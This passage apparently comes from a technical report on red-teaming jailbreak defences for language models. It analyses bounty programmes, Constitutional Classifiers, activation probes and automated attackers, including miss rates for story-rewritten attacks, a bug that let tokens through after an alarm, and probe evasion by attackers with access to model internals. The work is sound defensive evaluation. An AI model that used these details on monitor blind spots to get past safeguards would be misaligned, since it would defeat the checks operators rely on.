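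Attackers may also exploit flaws in the scoring instead of getting past the defence. In the bounty programme, the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Nine of 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none contained more than five answers in full detail. An automated search that Kramár and colleagues used to improve their attacks sometimes produced attacks that crashed the server, because the scoring at first counted a missing response as a success.

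One bounty report described an attack that seemed to beat the defence on every question, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. The bug is a weakness of the system, but it doesn't show that the classifier missed anything.

The benign refusal rate matters because a system that refused everything would be impossible to beat. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. However, the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractical. The result showed that a strong defence was possible, but it left open whether a usable system would be as strong.

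A report can include all of this without revealing the attacks. After a red-teaming exercise on Anthropic's agent monitoring, METR (2026) shared its 26-page report with Anthropic and a redacted version with some of its own staff. Readers without such access have to judge the result from the test's design.

### Known and newly generated attacks on the Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on two fixed sets of attacks not used in its training. The first set contained 17,108 prompts that combined published jailbreaks with short harmful requests. The second contained 431 harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. An automated grader compared the model's responses with those of a version without safety training, to make sure the rewriting had not made the requests harmless.

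The probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks and 42.46% (183 of 431) of the newly generated attacks. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 38% to 47%, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. The first figure is less precise than a set of 17,108 prompts would suggest, because those prompts reuse at most 918 underlying requests.

Which monitor does better also depends on the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more of the known jailbreaks than the probe (8.74%) but fewer of the new attacks (20.65%). An operator who tested only known jailbreaks would have preferred the probe, although it missed twice as many of the new attacks. The new set covers only one style of attack, and another style might favor the probe.

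Both miss rates depend on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The table compares the main results for this probe design with its results under a lower weight on missed attacks, which makes the threshold stricter.

| Weight of a missed attack | FPR, ordinary short prompts | FPR, ordinary long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
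| 1 | 0.21% | 0.37% | 7.67% | 69.61% |

At the lower false-positive rates, the probe misses more than two thirds of the new attacks, and even those rates are well above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production system refuses.

Kramár and colleagues had first tried a test in which the attacker adapted. An attacker model had ten turns per request and received feedback on whether each attempt had passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with repeating the first turn. If M of N first turns succeed on a request, the chance of at least one success in T independent tries is 1 − (1 − M/N)^T, the same formula as for false alarms in a session.

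Repetition did better than adaptation for every number of turns above one, so this attacker gained nothing from feedback. That result is weak evidence about more skilled attackers. The comparison is still useful in any live test, because without it a researcher can't tell whether attackers succeeded by learning or by trying many times.

The formula has to be applied to each request separately, because the average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many requests will succeed after repeated tries. Suppose the average is 20%. If every attempt on every request has a 20% chance of success, ten tries will succeed on 89% of requests. If attempts always succeed on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, ten tries will succeed on only 20%.

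Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Replaying attacks past the Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade adapts to the system it attacks, but it was run against Beam with its original safeguards and without the probe. It made 15,507 attacks across 88 harmful behaviors, and Gray Swan's judge counted 1,282 (8.27%) as successful.

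The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before the answer began and another 24 during the answer. That left 87 unflagged, or 0.56% of all attacks. This share rises to 0.72% if only alarms before the answer count, since a system may not be able to take back what it has already sent.

The probe looks less effective when results are counted by behavior instead of by attack. Without the probe, at least one attack succeeded on 77 of the 88 behaviors. With it, at least one attack succeeded without being flagged on 16 behaviors. This is a reduction by a factor of about five, compared with about 15 for the share of attacks that succeeded. The count by behavior is closer to what matters, because an attacker with one particular goal needs only one success.

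The remaining successes also seem to be concentrated in relatively few behaviors. The 77 behaviors had about 17 successful attacks each on average. If every behavior had the average number and the probe missed each attack independently with a probability of 6.8%, about 53 behaviors would have kept at least one success, but only 16 did. Uneven numbers of attacks could account for part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that the probe has particular blind spots, where repeated attempts would keep working.

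The replay used the threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, a high rate for a monitor that interrupts users. On the main test set, lowering that limit to 1% cut recall for harmful sessions from 94.1% to 80.2%. If recall on Shade's attacks also fell to 80.2%, about 1.6% of all attacks would have succeeded without an alarm, nearly three times the share in the replay.

As Alfano and colleagues point out, Shade received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were not optimized to evade the probe and it could not respond when an alarm would have ended a session. Gray Swan also supplied some of the probe's training data, so its attacks may resemble that data more than another attacker's would. The 0.56% therefore measures how well the probe catches attacks designed to beat something else, and a live attacker would probably do better.

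### Live attackers against Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that uses a probe as its first stage. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it live and made about 198,000 attempts. They produced one high-risk finding, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions, and no attack worked on all eight. An older system without a probe had 13 high-risk findings in 695,000 attempts, and four of those attacks worked on all eight questions.

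The table gives the results for all four systems in the study by Cunningham and colleagues. We calculated the intervals ourselves from the counts, assuming that findings occur independently at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
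| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

To see where these intervals come from, let λ be the expected number of findings in the whole test. The lower limit is the value at which one or more findings would have only a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the value at which one or none would. For the system with the probe, these conditions are

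1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and e^(−λ)·(1 + λ) = 0.025,

which give λ = 0.025 and λ = 5.57. Dividing by 198 thousand attempts gives the interval in the last row. The upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one.

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap. This alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. The newest system received 22% of the two systems' combined attempts and had one of their 14 findings. If both were equally hard to beat, it would have at most one finding about 15% of the time. The newest system would have needed about 360,000 attempts, still with only one finding, for the difference to pass the usual two-sided 5% test.

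Even the intervals from this calculation are too narrow, because attempts are not independent. The newest system received about 114 attempts per estimated hour of work, or roughly one every half minute, so most attempts must have been small steps in developing an attack. One person who finds a promising approach may also produce several findings. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This excludes people using the free access for other purposes, but it makes the denominator depend partly on the defence being tested.

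The rounds differed in their questions and rewards as well as their defences. Before testing the last two systems in the table, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading rubrics, for practice. They also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced those for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The net effect of these changes is unknown. Better preparation should make findings more likely, but lower rewards for partial success could make people less likely to pursue or submit an attack that works on only six questions, which would still be a high-risk finding.

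Those last two systems are the closest comparison because they used the same revised rules. The system with the probe had one finding and the earlier cascade had five, but the system with the probe faced only about a third as many attempts. If the two were equally hard to beat, a result at least this favorable to the system with the probe would occur about half the time. The test therefore gives no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to beat. The result is consistent with the probe making the defence cheaper to run without obviously weakening it.

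Discovery times are even harder to compare. The single finding against the newest system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note was the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a lone discovery, even if both systems are equally strong. The 30 hours also exclude the time spent by everyone who failed. Under the same Poisson limits, the total of 1,736 hours is consistent with an average effort per finding as low as about 310 hours.

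The bounty participants were not the strongest attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Such experts might also be able to find one for the system with the probe.

### When nobody succeeds

The 183 active participants in the original bounty programme found no universal jailbreak. By the earlier rule for zero events, at most about 1.6% of such participants would find one, at 95% confidence. Even a rate this low can matter, because a single success can defeat a defence if the attacker shares the method.

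A later public challenge shows why finding no universal jailbreak in a test is weak evidence that none exists. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four teams passed all eight levels, and one of those teams used a universal jailbreak. If one participant in 339 can find such an attack, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of finding none. The two results are therefore compatible even if the defences were equally strong, which they may not have been.

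Larger groups reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help if a different kind of attacker is much more capable. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the bounty programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

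The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes one of these programmes in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Over more than seven weeks, testers spent 430 hours and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a separate test of information security, the automated attacker found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, whereas human experts had needed about 102,200. An operator who relies on human testing could therefore overestimate a defence, because a better attacker may break it in a few hundred attempts even if it withstands 100,000 by humans.

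Automated attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Alfano and colleagues tried two on Beam, keeping its defences identical. Both attackers used the same language model and the same 100 harmful objectives, with up to 256 queries per objective. An established method that repeatedly refines its prompts succeeded on 54% of the objectives, and the company's own attacker, which could also backtrack and try other continuations, succeeded on 84%.

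In other research, attackers with access to a model's internals have evaded activation probes, and so have models trained against a probe. An operator whose model weights are public, or who uses a probe's scores in training, therefore needs tests that give the attacker the same advantages.

Operators can now use automated attackers to repeat live tests whenever they change the model, the probe or the threshold. They should run these tests at the threshold they intend to use in deployment, and report the results for each harmful behavior as well as the average. Human testers are still useful for finding approaches that the automated attacker doesn't try. Operators can then add successful attacks to a fixed set and use it to check whether old weaknesses have returned. But once developers have used that set to improve the monitor, the monitor's recall on it no longer indicates how well it will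 detect new attacks.
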